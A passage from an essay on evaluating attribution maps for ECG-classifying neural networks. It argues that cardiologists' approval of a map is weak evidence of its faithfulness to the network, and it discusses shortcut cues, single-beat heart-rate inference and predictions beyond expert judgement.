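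*ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of cardiology studies in which 43% of the studies didn't assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians tend to take the maps as reassurance and seldom change a patient's treatment because of them.

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, call for randomised studies in which some clinicians see only the network's prediction and others also see an explanation. The studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, how well confidence matches accuracy, and how often clinicians overrule the network when it is wrong. They would show whether maps help clinicians, but not whether the maps are faithful to the network. Including maps from a randomised network would address both questions. If clinicians rated those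 maps as highly as the real ones, their ratings would not be evidence about the network.

### Plausibility as evidence

A cardiologist's objection to a map can expose a serious fault in the network. Suppose a hospital records its sickest patients beside equipment that adds a faint electrical hum, and a network learns to recognise the hum. A faithful map would have scores scattered over the flat stretches between waves, where a cardiologist would see no reason for them. Prompted by the objection, an engineer could filter out the hum and run the network again to test whether its predictions depended on the hum. The map only has to be good enough to raise the suspicion, because the second run tests it.

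Cardiologists' approval of a map is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often they would also approve of an unfaithful map. Suppose they would approve of 90% of faithful maps. If they would also approve of 80% of unfaithful ones, because tall waves get high scores even in those, approval multiplies the odds that a map is faithful by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If they would approve of only 20% of unfaithful maps, it multiplies the odds by 4.5. Approval of high scores on the QRS complex is weak evidence, close to the 1.1 case. Approval would be stronger evidence if the map singled out a small P wave in the expected lead and stopped doing so for other diagnoses.

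Even then, the argument assumes that the network uses the evidence a cardiologist would use. Arends and colleagues' networks show that this assumption is unsafe. Two of their nine diagnoses, sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia, mean a slow and a fast heart rate. A doctor measures the rate from the time between beats, but these networks received only one representative beat. They still reached an average AUROC above 0.95, perhaps by using the interval from the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, which gets shorter as the heart speeds up. A faithful map would therefore highlight something other than the time between beats, which wasn't in the input.

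For some newer uses, attribution maps can't be compared with expert marks because none exist. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested their ECG models on 881,403 recordings from 11 datasets. Besides ordinary diagnoses, the models predict conditions that the researchers call invisible to the human eye. Their transformer identified weak pumping of the heart with an AUROC of 0.926 and, with an AUROC of 0.742, predicted which patients with a normal rhythm would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. A cardiologist can judge whether a highlighted wave makes physiological sense, but can't confirm that it is the right one.

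A highlighted wave also doesn't show which of its properties mattered. Arends and colleagues note that high scores on a T wave could refer to its height, shape or end time. A doctor will naturally assume the property that fits the diagnosis, and may approve of the map for a reason that has nothing to do with the network. Researchers could find out which property the network responds to by stretching the interval before the T wave while keeping the wave's shape, and then changing its height while keeping its timing.
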